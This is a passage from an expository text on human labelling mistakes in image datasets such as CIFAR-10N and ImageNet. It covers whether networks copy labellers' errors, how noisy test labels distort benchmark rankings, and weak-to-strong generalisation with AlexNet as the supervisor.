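Wei and colleagues tested this separately. Three labels are too few to estimate the transition matrix T(x) for a single picture, so the researchers pooled similar pictures. They sorted each class into five groups by comparing the pictures' activations in a network trained on the true classes, then counted how often labellers chose each wrong class in each group. The rates differed clearly between groups, whereas class-dependent noise would give all five groups of deer, for example, the same rates apart from chance. When the researchers generated artificial labels with the same overall confusion rates, the groups had nearly identical rates.

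A statistical test of the difference gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, which overstates the certainty because the test pools ten repetitions that reuse the same human labels. The results for single classes are easier to interpret. The difference was significant at the usual 5% level in nine of the ten classes, all except automobiles. In CIFAR-100N it was significant in about half of the 100 classes. For the other half, a fixed rate of confusion per class may describe the mistakes well enough, or there may have been too few labels to detect a difference.

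For a fair comparison, Wei and colleagues trained one ResNet-34 on the human labels and another on artificial labels with the same transition matrix, averaged over pictures.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy, human mistakes | Test accuracy, artificial mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | taken as 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
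| CIFAR-10N, one labeller per picture | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original | taken as 0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100N, one labeller per picture | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

In the row for one labeller per picture, the network's error rate was 7.1% with the original labels, 9.0% with artificial mistakes and 15.0% with human ones. The two noisy training sets had the same share of wrong labels and the same share of trucks labelled "automobile", but the mistakes fell on different trucks. About six percentage points of error therefore come from which pictures were mislabelled.

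The gap almost disappears for CIFAR-100N. Wei and colleagues don't explain why, but the result fits their finding that, for half of the dataset's classes, the mistakes did not detectably depend on the picture.

The human mistakes in CIFAR-10N could also be largely overcome in training. DivideMix, one of the more elaborate methods compared, trains two networks, picks out the labels that seem reliable and treats the other pictures as unlabelled. It reached 95.2% accuracy on the single-labeller set and 92.6% on the worst set, within about a percentage point of its results with artificial mistakes. This suggests that most misjudged pictures in CIFAR-10N resembled others that were mostly labelled correctly, so a method that discounts isolated labels could find the right class.

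### When the most common label is wrong

CIFAR-100N needed a different procedure because workers in a trial run took five to six minutes per picture to choose among 100 classes. In the final version, they first chose one of 20 groups, such as "trees" or "small mammals", and then one of the four to six classes in it, each shown with an example picture. Only one worker labelled each picture, which was enlarged to 96 pixels wide. The labels differed from the original class in 40.20% of cases and were in the wrong group in 25.60%.

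Some of the measured noise comes from disagreements about which object to label, rather than mistakes. For example, some photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The original label is "flatfish", but many workers answered "man", which is also correct. Workers used the label "man" at least 750 times, although only 500 training pictures belong to that class.

For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. Workers used "streetcar" only about 200 times in the whole set, so at most 40% of the 500 streetcars received their proper label. The effect on a network depends on how the mistakes were distributed. One possibility is that each streetcar has a 40% chance of being recognised by whoever sees it. Cross-entropy then favours a wrong class for every streetcar if most of the remaining labels agree on one alternative. Another possibility is that all labellers recognise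 the clearest 40% of the streetcars and none recognise the rest. A network can then learn to label the clear ones correctly and the rest incorrectly.

CIFAR-100N has only one label per picture, which is not enough to distinguish these situations. More labels per picture would distinguish them, but a majority vote would not correct the labels in either, for the same reason it could not correct the labels on the seamed strawberries. Wei and colleagues saw a hint of this in their trial run, where combining three labels reduced the noise rate less than it had for CIFAR-10.

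Votes do help when labellers make different mistakes. For *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 15 kinds of animal in four groups of lookalikes. The pictures came from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife they have seen, and several of its users had confirmed each identification. Twenty student assistants, some with extra training, then labelled about 10,500 of the pictures. Single labels were right 67.3% of the time, and a vote among about five labellers was right 80.7%.

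Some of the remaining mistakes may be impossible for ordinary labellers to correct, however many are asked. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation set with a small trained team and found that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, an American species that evolved to look almost the same. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A hundred more people looking at the snake would probably not have settled which species it was, because the decisive evidence was the photograph's origin.

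### Networks trained with pictures left out

Lower accuracy shows that human labelling mistakes harm networks, but not that networks learn to make the same mistakes. A network that gives a mislabelled training picture its wrong label may have memorised that label. To distinguish memorising from learning to make the mistake, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, checked how networks classified a picture when it was missing from their training set.

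They started from one of the single-labeller versions of CIFAR-10N and selected a group of pictures, half with wrong labels and half with correct ones. They then trained 1,500 networks and each time left out a random 30% of the group. Any one picture was therefore absent from about 450 training sets and present in about 1,050. For each picture x with label ỹ they estimated two probabilities:

- the inclusion probability, the share of networks that answer ỹ when the picture was in their training set;
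- the exclusion probability, the share of networks that answer ỹ when it was not.

The first probability minus the second is a memorisation score, which Lim and colleagues took from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. A high score means that the network memorised the label, but a low score can mean either that both probabilities are high or that both are low, so Lim and colleagues also plotted them separately.

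| Inclusion probability | Exclusion probability | Memorisation score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Other pictures are enough to teach the label |
| High | Low | High | The network memorised the label |
| Low | Low | Low | The network did not learn the label at all |

Most correct labels belong in the first row, as do a noticeable number of the wrong human labels. Networks that had never seen the picture predicted the labeller's mistake, often with both probabilities above 0.6. Few artificial wrong labels with the same confusion rates fell in this region. Lim and colleagues infer the difference from the density of points in a plot, so its size is hard to state.

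They then examined where these pictures lie in the features of CLIP, a model that was pretrained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text and places similar pictures near each other. Many of the mislabelled pictures formed tight clusters inside the region of their true class, especially among deer and cats, and the wrong label tended to be the nearest other class. Pictures in one cluster of deer were often labelled "horse", and pictures in a cluster of airplanes were often labelled "ship" or "bird".

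This is the most direct sign so far that a network can learn a labeller's judgment. The network must have learned from other pictures that animals of this appearance get the label "horse", and then applied this to a new one. It can't have memorised the label of a picture it never saw, and random labelling slips can't explain the answer either. In CLIP's features these animals cluster among the deer, so the pictures apparently contain enough evidence to classify them correctly. In that respect they are more like the wax strawberry with the visible seam than the perfect replica.

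The ten deer examples that Lim and colleagues print look like moose, and they suspect that the original CIFAR labels may be wrong or that the animals fall outside the intended classes. Moose belong to the deer family, so "deer" is still the best of the ten answers and "horse" is still a mistake. But the list of classes has no obvious place for a moose, and a worker with five seconds could understandably choose "horse". The deer are therefore a weaker example than a picture of an ordinary stag would be, but the same pattern also appears in cats and airplanes.

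A larger share of the artificial mistakes than of the human ones had low memorisation scores. The researchers had first expected the opposite, because they thought networks would learn human mistakes as patterns. Most of these low-scoring artificial mistakes belonged in the last row of the table, where the networks failed to learn the label even after training on it. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST experiments, however, networks eventually memorised nearly all their wrong labels. Memorisation evidently depends on the pictures and the training method, so the score alone is a poor guide to what a network has learned.

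A network can reproduce these mistakes without representing a person. If it calls some deer horses, it may only have a "horse" class with an unusual boundary. On the behavioural test, its answers for these pictures match the labellers' judgment. The internal test is unresolved because Lim and colleagues looked for clusters in CLIP's features, not in the activations of their 1,500 networks.

### Copying a labeller or sharing a difficulty

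These results do not prove that the networks learned anything from the labellers' mistakes. Deer look like horses, especially at 32 pixels, and a network might confuse them whatever labels it was trained on. I will say that a network and a labeller share a difficulty when they make the same mistake because the picture is hard. A network copies a labeller if it makes the mistake because of the labels, and would have answered correctly had they been correct.

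The leave-out experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Its artificial labels put the mistakes on different deer, so it doesn't show how a network would classify the moose-like ones if nobody had mislabelled them. Wei and colleagues' accuracies help a little. The network trained on human labels had an error rate of 15.0%, compared with 7.1% for the one trained on the original labels, so the second network avoided at least half of the first one's errors. Difficulty alone can't account for those. But the figures don't show whether the extra errors were the same ones that labellers make.

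Lim and colleagues produced a cleaner case of copying by designing artificial mistakes. They chose random centres within each class, on a map made from CLIP's features, and gave every picture within a certain distance of a centre the label of the nearest other class. Because the centres were random, there was no particular reason for the mislabelled pictures to be hard to classify. For comparison, they placed the same number of mistakes near the boundary where a trained network was already unsure.

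| CIFAR-10 labels wrong | Accuracy, mistakes near the boundary | Accuracy, mistakes in random clusters | Accuracy of a perfect predictor of the cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 84.4% | 75.4% | about 65% |
| 70% | 46.6% | 27.2% | about 30% |

The last column gives the calculated accuracy of a network that predicts the labels perfectly, and so is right only where the labels are. The calculation assumes that new pictures fall into the clusters as often as the training pictures do. With 35% of the labels wrong, the network reproduced some of the mistakes and avoided others. With 70% wrong, it was about as accurate as a perfect predictor of the labels would be. Networks can therefore copy mistakes on pictures they would otherwise classify with little trouble, provided that similar pictures have the same wrong label. An algorithm produced these labels, so they don't show how often human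 labellers give similar pictures the same wrong label.

#### One network for each labeller

*Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence because its labels came from real people. The researchers asked 32 students to sort aerial photographs, 256 pixels wide, into six classes: airplane, freeway, runway, beach, forest and river. The students first studied 30 labelled examples and practised on 30 more. They then labelled 240 pictures by pressing keys, seeing each one for at most two seconds.

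The researchers trained separate networks on each student's labels, using three designs (VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the networks on 360 other photographs with known classes. They counted how often each student and each network made each of the 30 possible kinds of mistake, such as calling a river a freeway, and measured how closely the students' rankings of mistakes agreed with the networks'.

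Networks and students might make the same mistakes simply because everyone confuses certain pictures, such as rivers and freeways. To test this, Peng and colleagues also paired networks with students at random 1,000 times. If shared difficulty were the only cause, a network's mistakes would resemble other students' as much as those of the student whose labels it had learned from. On new pictures, the networks' mistakes resembled their own students' more in all three designs (p < 0.0001), so the individual student's labelling had influenced them.

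For each percentage point of accuracy that a student's labels lost, the networks trained on them lost only about half a point (0.56, 0.42 or 0.46, depending on the design).

The experiment provides limited evidence about judgment, for two reasons. First, it compared kinds of mistake, not single pictures, so it shows that networks learned how often a student confused two classes, but not that they learned which rivers misled the student. Second, a network could copy mistakes made by mixing up two keys just as well as mistakes of perception. Even artificial mistakes spread evenly over pictures and classes left a detectable resemblance, probably because some imbalance arises by chance with 40 training pictures per class. The resemblance was stronger for the students' real mistakes than for any of the three artificial kinds that Peng and colleagues tried.

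#### Evidence that networks err alike

Liu, Wei and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (AAAI 2025). They trained networks on 40,000 of the CIFAR-10N pictures, using standard training and twelve methods meant to withstand wrong labels, and compared the networks' answers on the remaining 10,000 with the human labels. The networks made much the same mistakes as each other, but these differed from the mistakes of the people who had supplied their labels.

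The reported figures for pairs allow a rough measure of how much mistakes overlap. The network with standard training was wrong on 15.0% of the pictures, and one set of human labels on 18.1%. At least one of the two was right on 95.8%, so both were wrong on 4.2%, about one and a half times the 2.7% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A second network, trained by a method called co-teaching, was wrong on 10.1%. The two networks' mistakes overlapped more than those of the first network and the human labels. Both networks were wrong on 7.7% of the pictures, about five times the 1.5% expected by chance.

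The pattern persisted when Liu and colleagues trained networks on different label sets or used networks with different designs. This suggests that networks share difficulties that people don't have, but several features of the comparison weaken it as evidence against copying. Each "labeller" combines labels from hundreds of workers, and many of their mistakes are slips that no one else would make. A network that had learned the typical worker's judgment perfectly would not reproduce those slips. Two people also differed in which pictures they got wrong. The three label sets come from the same pool of workers, so networks trained on different sets could still have learned the same systematic mistakes. Most of the training methods are also designed to keep a network from learning the errors in its labels.

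A fairer comparison would use only the mistakes that most labellers make, which requires many labels per picture. The earlier CIFAR-10H dataset has about 51 for each CIFAR-10 test picture, and Liu and colleagues used it to measure difficulty. Networks did worse on pictures over which labellers hesitated or disagreed, which is good evidence that people and networks find some of the same pictures difficult. But people were only slightly less accurate on the pictures about which networks were unsure, and for the least certain answers people did better than the networks.

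#### An experiment that would separate them

To tell whether a network copies a labeller's mistakes or makes the same ones because the pictures are hard, researchers would have to train the same network on the same pictures with different labels. They would need two labellers, A and B, who make different systematic mistakes. Both would also have to label new pictures that no network trains on. The informative cases are the new pictures that A misjudges and B gets right.

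| Labels used for training | Answer if the network copies its labeller | Answer if the network shares a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A's | A's wrong class | Wrong class |
| B's | True class | Wrong class |
| Correct ones | True class | Wrong class |

Peng and colleagues compared the first two rows, but only for kinds of mistake. The last row is missing for Lim and colleagues' deer. Someone could fill it in by training another batch of networks on the original CIFAR-10 labels, again leaving pictures out, and counting how many call the same deer horses. If few do, the labels caused the mistake.

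A network's mistake may require both a resemblance between two classes and wrong labels in the training data, because a few wrong labels can change the network's answer on a difficult picture. If a network trained on correct labels would give a picture of a deer a confidence of 0.55 for "deer" and 0.45 for "horse", a modest number of similar deer mislabelled as horses could reverse the order.

### Larger pictures and pretrained models

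Many of the mistakes in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N may be due to the tiny pictures. Wei and colleagues attribute confusions such as snake with worm, which affected about 20% of the pictures in those two classes, to the low resolution. Larger photographs would presumably remove many of these mistakes, but not all. The labellers of *dopanim* had high-quality photographs and still chose the wrong animal a third of the time, nearly always within the right group of lookalikes. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are incorrect.

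*dopanim* also contains a hint that people and networks may find the same animals hard to tell apart. Herde and colleagues trained DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, on the animals' true classes and plotted its features. The four groups of animals were clearly separated, but species within a group lay close together. The network had never been exposed to a labeller's mistake, yet it placed the animals that people confuse close together. If a network trained on the human labels confused these species, it would therefore have to be compared with this one before anyone could conclude that it had copied the labellers' mistake.

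Pretraining protects against scattered mistakes, as Zhu and colleagues found when they trained only a linear classifier on frozen features. It may protect less well against clustered ones. Lim and colleagues found that the mislabelled deer formed tight clusters in a pretrained model's features, and a simple classifier built on those features could learn to treat such a cluster as horses. Their results with artificial clusters also suggest weaker protection. A method that takes labels from neighbouring pictures in CLIP's features reached 97.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 35% of the labels were wrong near the boundary, but 91.7% when the wrong labels formed clusters. With 70% of the labels wrong in clusters, its accuracy fell to 18.6%, below that of ordinary training.

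The effect is clearer in language models. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a pretrained model to tag parts of speech in tweets that had both expert and crowd labels. They replaced up to 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. Accuracy on the expert labels stayed high when the wrong labels were random or depended only on the true class, but it fell steadily as they added more wrong labels from people who had disagreed with the experts. With the more challenging kinds of human mistake, the model also increasingly agreed with test labels that contained similar mistakes, which means it was learning to predict the crowd's labels. The study used text rather than images, but it shows that extensive pretraining on other data doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning systematic mistakes in the labels it is later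 trained on.

A model that was never trained on a team's labels can help find that team's mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a test with 2,972 difficult ImageNet pictures, on most of which GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text, had disagreed with trained labellers. For each picture, the labellers saw four candidate answers in random order, with their sources hidden: GPT-4o's, their team's earlier label, the original ImageNet label and the answer of another model, SigLIP 2. They accepted GPT-4o's answer for about half of the pictures, either alone or in addition to their earlier label. For roughly another third, they kept at least part of their earlier label and added nothing from GPT-4o. Because the labellers were judging from photographs, the test can only expose mistakes that people recognise once they see the alternative,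 and it could miss a confusion like that between the sidewinder and the viper.

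## Test sets that share the labellers' mistakes

Researchers could measure the harm done by the labellers' mistakes in CIFAR-10N because they also had CIFAR-10's original labels. Most people who train a classifier have only one set of labels. They hold back some of the labelled pictures as a test set and report accuracy, the share of these pictures on which the network's answer matches the label. This shows whether the network has merely memorised its training set, but not whether it has learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

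We want to know P(f(X) = Y), the probability that the network's answer f(X) is the true class Y, but the test measures P(f(X) = Ỹ), the probability that the answer matches the human label Ỹ. A network gets the highest possible score by always giving the label people most often choose, even when that label is wrong.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, of which 950 are ordinary and correctly labelled. The other 50 show wax strawberries with a visible seam, and labellers called 40 of them "strawberry". One network classifies all 50 as wax, and another classifies all 50 as real.

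| Network | Right on ordinary pictures (of 950) | Matches the label on wax (of 50) | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises wax | 931 | 10 | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| Copies the labellers | 912 | 40 | 95.2% | 91.2% |

The copying network scores 1.1 percentage points higher on this test set, although it is worse on both kinds of picture. A larger test set of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

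Symmetric noise in the test labels is much less dangerous. If a share e of the labels in a test set with K classes is wrong, a network with true accuracy a has an expected score of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a) · e/(K − 1)

If wrong test labels are spread randomly and evenly over the other classes, a network's measured score rises with its true accuracy, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below the same limit as for training labels. With ten classes and 10% wrong labels, networks that are right 95% and 90% of the time score 85.6% and 81.1%. Both scores are too low, but the better network still ranks first.

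Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, deliberately produced the harmful case by putting the same artificial systematic errors into the training and validation sets. Validation accuracy stayed high even with 25% of the labels wrong, while the models' true performance got worse. The paper names neither the dataset nor the model, and one of its two authors works for a data-labelling company, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it. The experiment with mislabelled clothing pictures is better documented. In that experiment, the network that recognised fewer clothes agreed with more of the held-out labels.

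### Searching for wrong test labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets, six of pictures, three of text and one of sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious ones:

1. A network gives each example a confidence for every class, without having trained on that example.
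2. For each class j, the method averages the network's confidence in j over all examples labelled j. This average is the threshold for j.
3. If an example labelled i has a confidence in j above j's threshold, the method counts it as probably belonging to j. These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
4. The method flags that many examples, starting with those where the confidence in the label falls furthest below the confidence in some other class.

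Five Mechanical Turk labellers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. They saw typical examples of the labelled class and of the class the network predicted, and chose whether the flagged example belonged to the first, the second, both or neither. Northcutt and his co-authors counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it. On average, this confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

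The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles by players of an online game. ImageNet's validation set had 2,916 confirmed errors, or 5.8%. For 1,428 of these pictures, a majority of the labellers chose the network's class instead. For the rest, they mostly saw both classes or reached no majority.

These rates are lower bounds, since the labellers checked only the examples the method had flagged. To see what it had missed, experts reviewed about 1,900 flagged and unflagged ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the Mechanical Turk labellers' five. They found problems with the labels of 16% of the unflagged pictures, which would bring the total for the validation set close to 20%. But in more than half of these cases the original label was correct and another class was correct too, so the 20%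 overstates the rate of plain mistakes.

Confident learning is also weakest on the mistakes that matter most here. It flags a label when a network's prediction differs from it, but a network that has learned the labellers' mistake predicts the same wrong label. SimiFeat, another detection method, has a similar weakness. It compares each label with those of the most similar examples, assuming that similar examples share a true class (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023, *AQuA*). If labellers call nearly every seamed wax strawberry real, a mislabelled strawberry's neighbours will mostly have the same wrong label, so SimiFeat won't flag it.

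### Smaller networks and corrected labels

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 pretrained ImageNet networks on the original and the corrected labels. The corrections barely changed the networks' ranking over the whole validation set, but nearly reversed it on the 1,428 pictures with a new label.

| Network | Matches original label | Rank | Matches corrected label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
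| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras version) | 14.9% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

NASNet-large, a much bigger network than ResNet-18, gave the wrong original label three times as often. It can't have memorised these labels, because it never trained on the pictures. The paper suggests that larger networks can fit more of the patterns in the training labels, including those in labellers' mistakes. It also suggests that designers may have settled on the newer networks partly because those networks scored well on these test labels. Its experiments don't separate the two explanations.

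How much this matters depends on how common such pictures are. If they make up a share N of the test set, and a network is right on a share c of them and a share b of the others, its corrected accuracy is

N · c + (1 − N) · b

N is about 2.9% in ImageNet. Northcutt and his co-authors raised it by leaving out more and more correctly labelled pictures, and they report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when N reaches 9%. This is hard to reconcile with the table. ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the corrected pictures, but at N = 9% that lead makes up for a deficit of only about 0.9 points on the others. ResNet-50 normally beats ResNet-18 on ImageNet by about six points, so ResNet-18 would overtake it when N was nearer 40%.

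For CIFAR-10, the paper reports that VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 when N rises by only five points. That result is based on 18 corrected pictures, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got seven.

There are also reasons to doubt that size explains the reversal. Two versions of SqueezeNet, a very small network, ranked 32nd and 33rd on the corrected labels. The two versions of ResNet-50 are the same size but ranked 2nd and 28th. A ResNet-50 had also proposed the new labels, which favours networks that tend to give the same answers, and three ResNets were among the top five. The study gives good evidence that networks differ in how often they reproduce wrong labels, but much weaker evidence that smaller networks do so less often.

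### Relabelling ImageNet

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, gave labellers a choice between classes, which ImageNet's original labellers did not have. Six networks proposed candidate labels for each picture in the validation set, and the original label was always included. Five labellers then saw the picture with up to eight candidates and answered yes, no or maybe for each one. A statistical method from 1979 combined their answers, giving less weight to labellers who seemed to make more errors. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote, because it may have come from an expert's website.

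The result, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which ended up with no label. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the picture's labels.

Among the weaker half of the networks tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with about 0.86 extra points on ReaL, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. The original labels matched ReaL on 90.0% of the pictures, and the two best single networks reached 90.5%.

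The gains shrank partly because networks had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet would use. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Picking at random among the correct labels would match the original label on 29.9% of these pictures. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of the time, matched it on 71.1%. Beyer and colleagues found that the strongest networks beat random choice across 253 ambiguous classes.

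Results from Tsipras and colleagues suggest that these networks don't simply name the most prominent object. Among 2,156 pictures with several objects, they found 650 where most labellers chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. Networks still gave the ImageNet label on these pictures far more often than they would by chance. Nobody has misperceived these pictures, but a network scores higher on them if it has learned which object the labelling process tends to pick.

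ReaL may also contain labellers' mistakes. Beyer's team kept the original label without human review if all six networks agreed with it, which happened for 25,111 of the 50,000 pictures. Most of those labels are probably right, but they would include any mistake that all six networks had learned from their training labels.

### Current models on old and new labels

Volkov and colleagues avoided that gap by having trained labellers go through the entire validation set from scratch. About a third of the pictures showed objects of more than one class. The team considers 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those for the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

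They published their labels in August 2026 with results for recent models, leaving out the pictures with no valid class. The last column covers 2,763 pictures where the labellers rejected the original label and chose exactly one other.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Pictures where one new label replaces the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
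| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

EVA-02, which trained on ImageNet's labels, is the most accurate on both sets. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, general models that accept pictures and text, gain five or six points from the new labels. Some of that gain comes from a more lenient rule that now accepts any of a picture's valid labels. The last column, which doesn't depend on that rule, reverses the order of EVA-02 and the general models.

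A low score in the last column could mean that EVA-02 copies the old mistakes or that it makes new ones. The same team's earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, makes it possible to tell. For each model, the paper gives the share of answers that match the original label and the share that are right by both sets of labels. The difference is the share that only the original label supports, and all of those answers fall on the 2,972 pictures whose original label the team rejected but for which it found another class. Dividing by the number of such pictures gives the following split:

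| Model | Gives the rejected original label | Gives a new label | Gives neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% | 31% |

EVA-02 gave the rejected ImageNet label about twice as often as a new one. The relabelling had left out most kinds of wildlife, so species that only an expert can tell apart account for few of these cases. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL did not favour the original labels, as they should have if the images were simply hard for people and networks in the same way. This suggests that EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 learned some of ImageNet's mistakes from training on its labels. The comparison does not isolate the effect of those labels, because the models differ in many other ways and the labellers saw a model's suggestions while they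 worked.

The labellers also revised the new labels after comparing them with GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on these pictures then rose from 34% to 55%, although its answers had not changed.

Collecting new pictures doesn't remove the problem if people label them the old way. ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 pictures from the 2019 reconstruction of ImageNet's labelling process. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer on 6,801 of them, and Volkov and his co-authors found that this answer contradicted the label 11.2% of the time. On the relabelled ImageNet, the models' shared answer was wrong only 4.7% of the time. If their shared answers are wrong equally often on both sets, at least 436 of ImageNetV2's labels are incorrect.

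### Corrected labels are also judgments

The corrected labels in all these studies come mostly from people who looked at the same photographs for longer, with better instructions and more labels to choose from. This removes many mistakes, but people can still mislabel a picture after a closer look. In one picture that Northcutt's team published, the original label is "tick" and the labellers preferred the network's suggestion, "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. Even the experts in that study agreed at first on only 77% of the pictures and settled the rest by discussion.

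Volkov's team had seven labellers, none an expert on wildlife, who looked up difficult species online. Some of the pictures don't show enough to determine the right label. Two of these pictures show white cream on someone's skin. The labellers called it body paint in the picture with a festival-like background and sunscreen in the one taken on a beach, and the team describes these answers as educated guesses.

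When a network's output matches the corrected label and not the original one, it has usually matched a careful human judgment instead of a hasty one. This is poor evidence that the network has learned the object if careful labellers are likely to be fooled too. For example, if the seam on a wax strawberry were so faint that the second group of labellers also missed it, the audit would confirm the label "strawberry", and a network that detected the seam and classified the object as wax would be marked wrong on both the original and the corrected test.

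## When a classifier does better than its labeller

A test set that treats people's labels as correct can't show a network doing better than people. To test whether a network can outperform the source of its labels, researchers need test labels that are more accurate than that source's. They often use a small, outdated network as the labeller and keep ImageNet's own labels for testing. The small network's mistakes depend on what each picture shows, so they don't average out as readily as random ones.

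### AlexNet as the supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained capable models (the students) on labels from less capable ones (the weak supervisors). Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

Most of the paper's experiments used language models, but one used images. AlexNet, the network that won ImageNet's 2012 competition, labelled pictures from ImageNet's validation set. The students were networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels. Burns and colleagues froze these networks and trained only a linear classifier, which scores each class using a weighted sum of the networks' activations. A language model's pretraining data may include human answers to similar questions, but DINO used no labels, so these students' skill couldn't have come from such answers.

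The usual measure of success compares the student with the same student trained on true labels, whose accuracy serves as a ceiling:

share of the gap closed = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A share of 0 means that the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a share of 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy. The students in the 2023 experiment closed about half the gap.

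Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the experiment and added three other sets of pictures.

| Pictures | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.90% | 66.83% | 74.49% | 61% |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 43.83% | 46.82% | 94.76% | 6% |
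| Tissue samples from several hospitals | 66.90% | 67.83% | 97.93% | 3% |
| Satellite pictures | 26.18% | 25.68% | 59.72% | −1% |

AlexNet labelled 55% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, and the student trained on its labels got 67% right. More elaborate training methods, some with seven supervisors, raised the student's accuracy to at most 68.6%.

The "true" labels for ImageNet are the ones its labellers accepted, and AlexNet had learned from labels of the same kind. The student therefore became better than AlexNet at predicting people's judgments, but the experiment doesn't show that it recognises objects better than people do.

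On the other three sets, AlexNet labelled pictures from cameras, hospitals or periods absent from its training set. Its students gained very little accuracy, and the one trained on satellite pictures lost some. Jeon and colleagues also corrupted ImageNet pictures in 19 ways, and for 11 of these corruptions the student was less accurate than AlexNet.

The results on animal pictures show that a capable student can still follow a poor supervisor. The student classified 95% of the pictures correctly when trained on true labels, so its features were good enough to tell the animals apart, but it got more than half wrong when trained on AlexNet's labels. Familiar backgrounds may have contributed to the 95%, because the training and test pictures came from the same cameras, but both versions of the student had that advantage.

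### Inherited and filtered errors

We can calculate which mistakes a student copies from its supervisor if we replace classes with numbers and use squared loss. Let f(x) be the right answer for picture x and g(x) the supervisor's label, so the supervisor's error is e(x) = g(x) − f(x). Write ‖h‖² for the average of h(x)² over all pictures. The supervisor's risk, meaning its mean squared error, is ‖e‖².

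The student can compute only the functions in some set S. For a linear classifier on frozen features, S contains every weighted sum of those features. With enough pictures, training finds the function in S that lies closest to g. This function is the projection Pg, and finding it is like dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a plane. Any function h splits in this way into a part Ph that lies in S and a remainder Qh = h − Ph that is perpendicular to S, which means that the product of Qh with any function in S averages to zero. The student's error is therefore

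Pg − f = P(f + e) − f = Pe − Qf

Since Pe lies in S and Qf is perpendicular to it, Pythagoras' theorem gives

student's risk = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The first term is the risk the student would have with clean labels, which comes from its own limitations. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student inherits. The student filters out the rest of that error, Qe, so it doesn't appear. The supervisor's risk is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², so the student does better than its supervisor exactly when ‖Qe‖² is larger than ‖Qf‖². *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) derives this formula for any weighted combination of supervisors.

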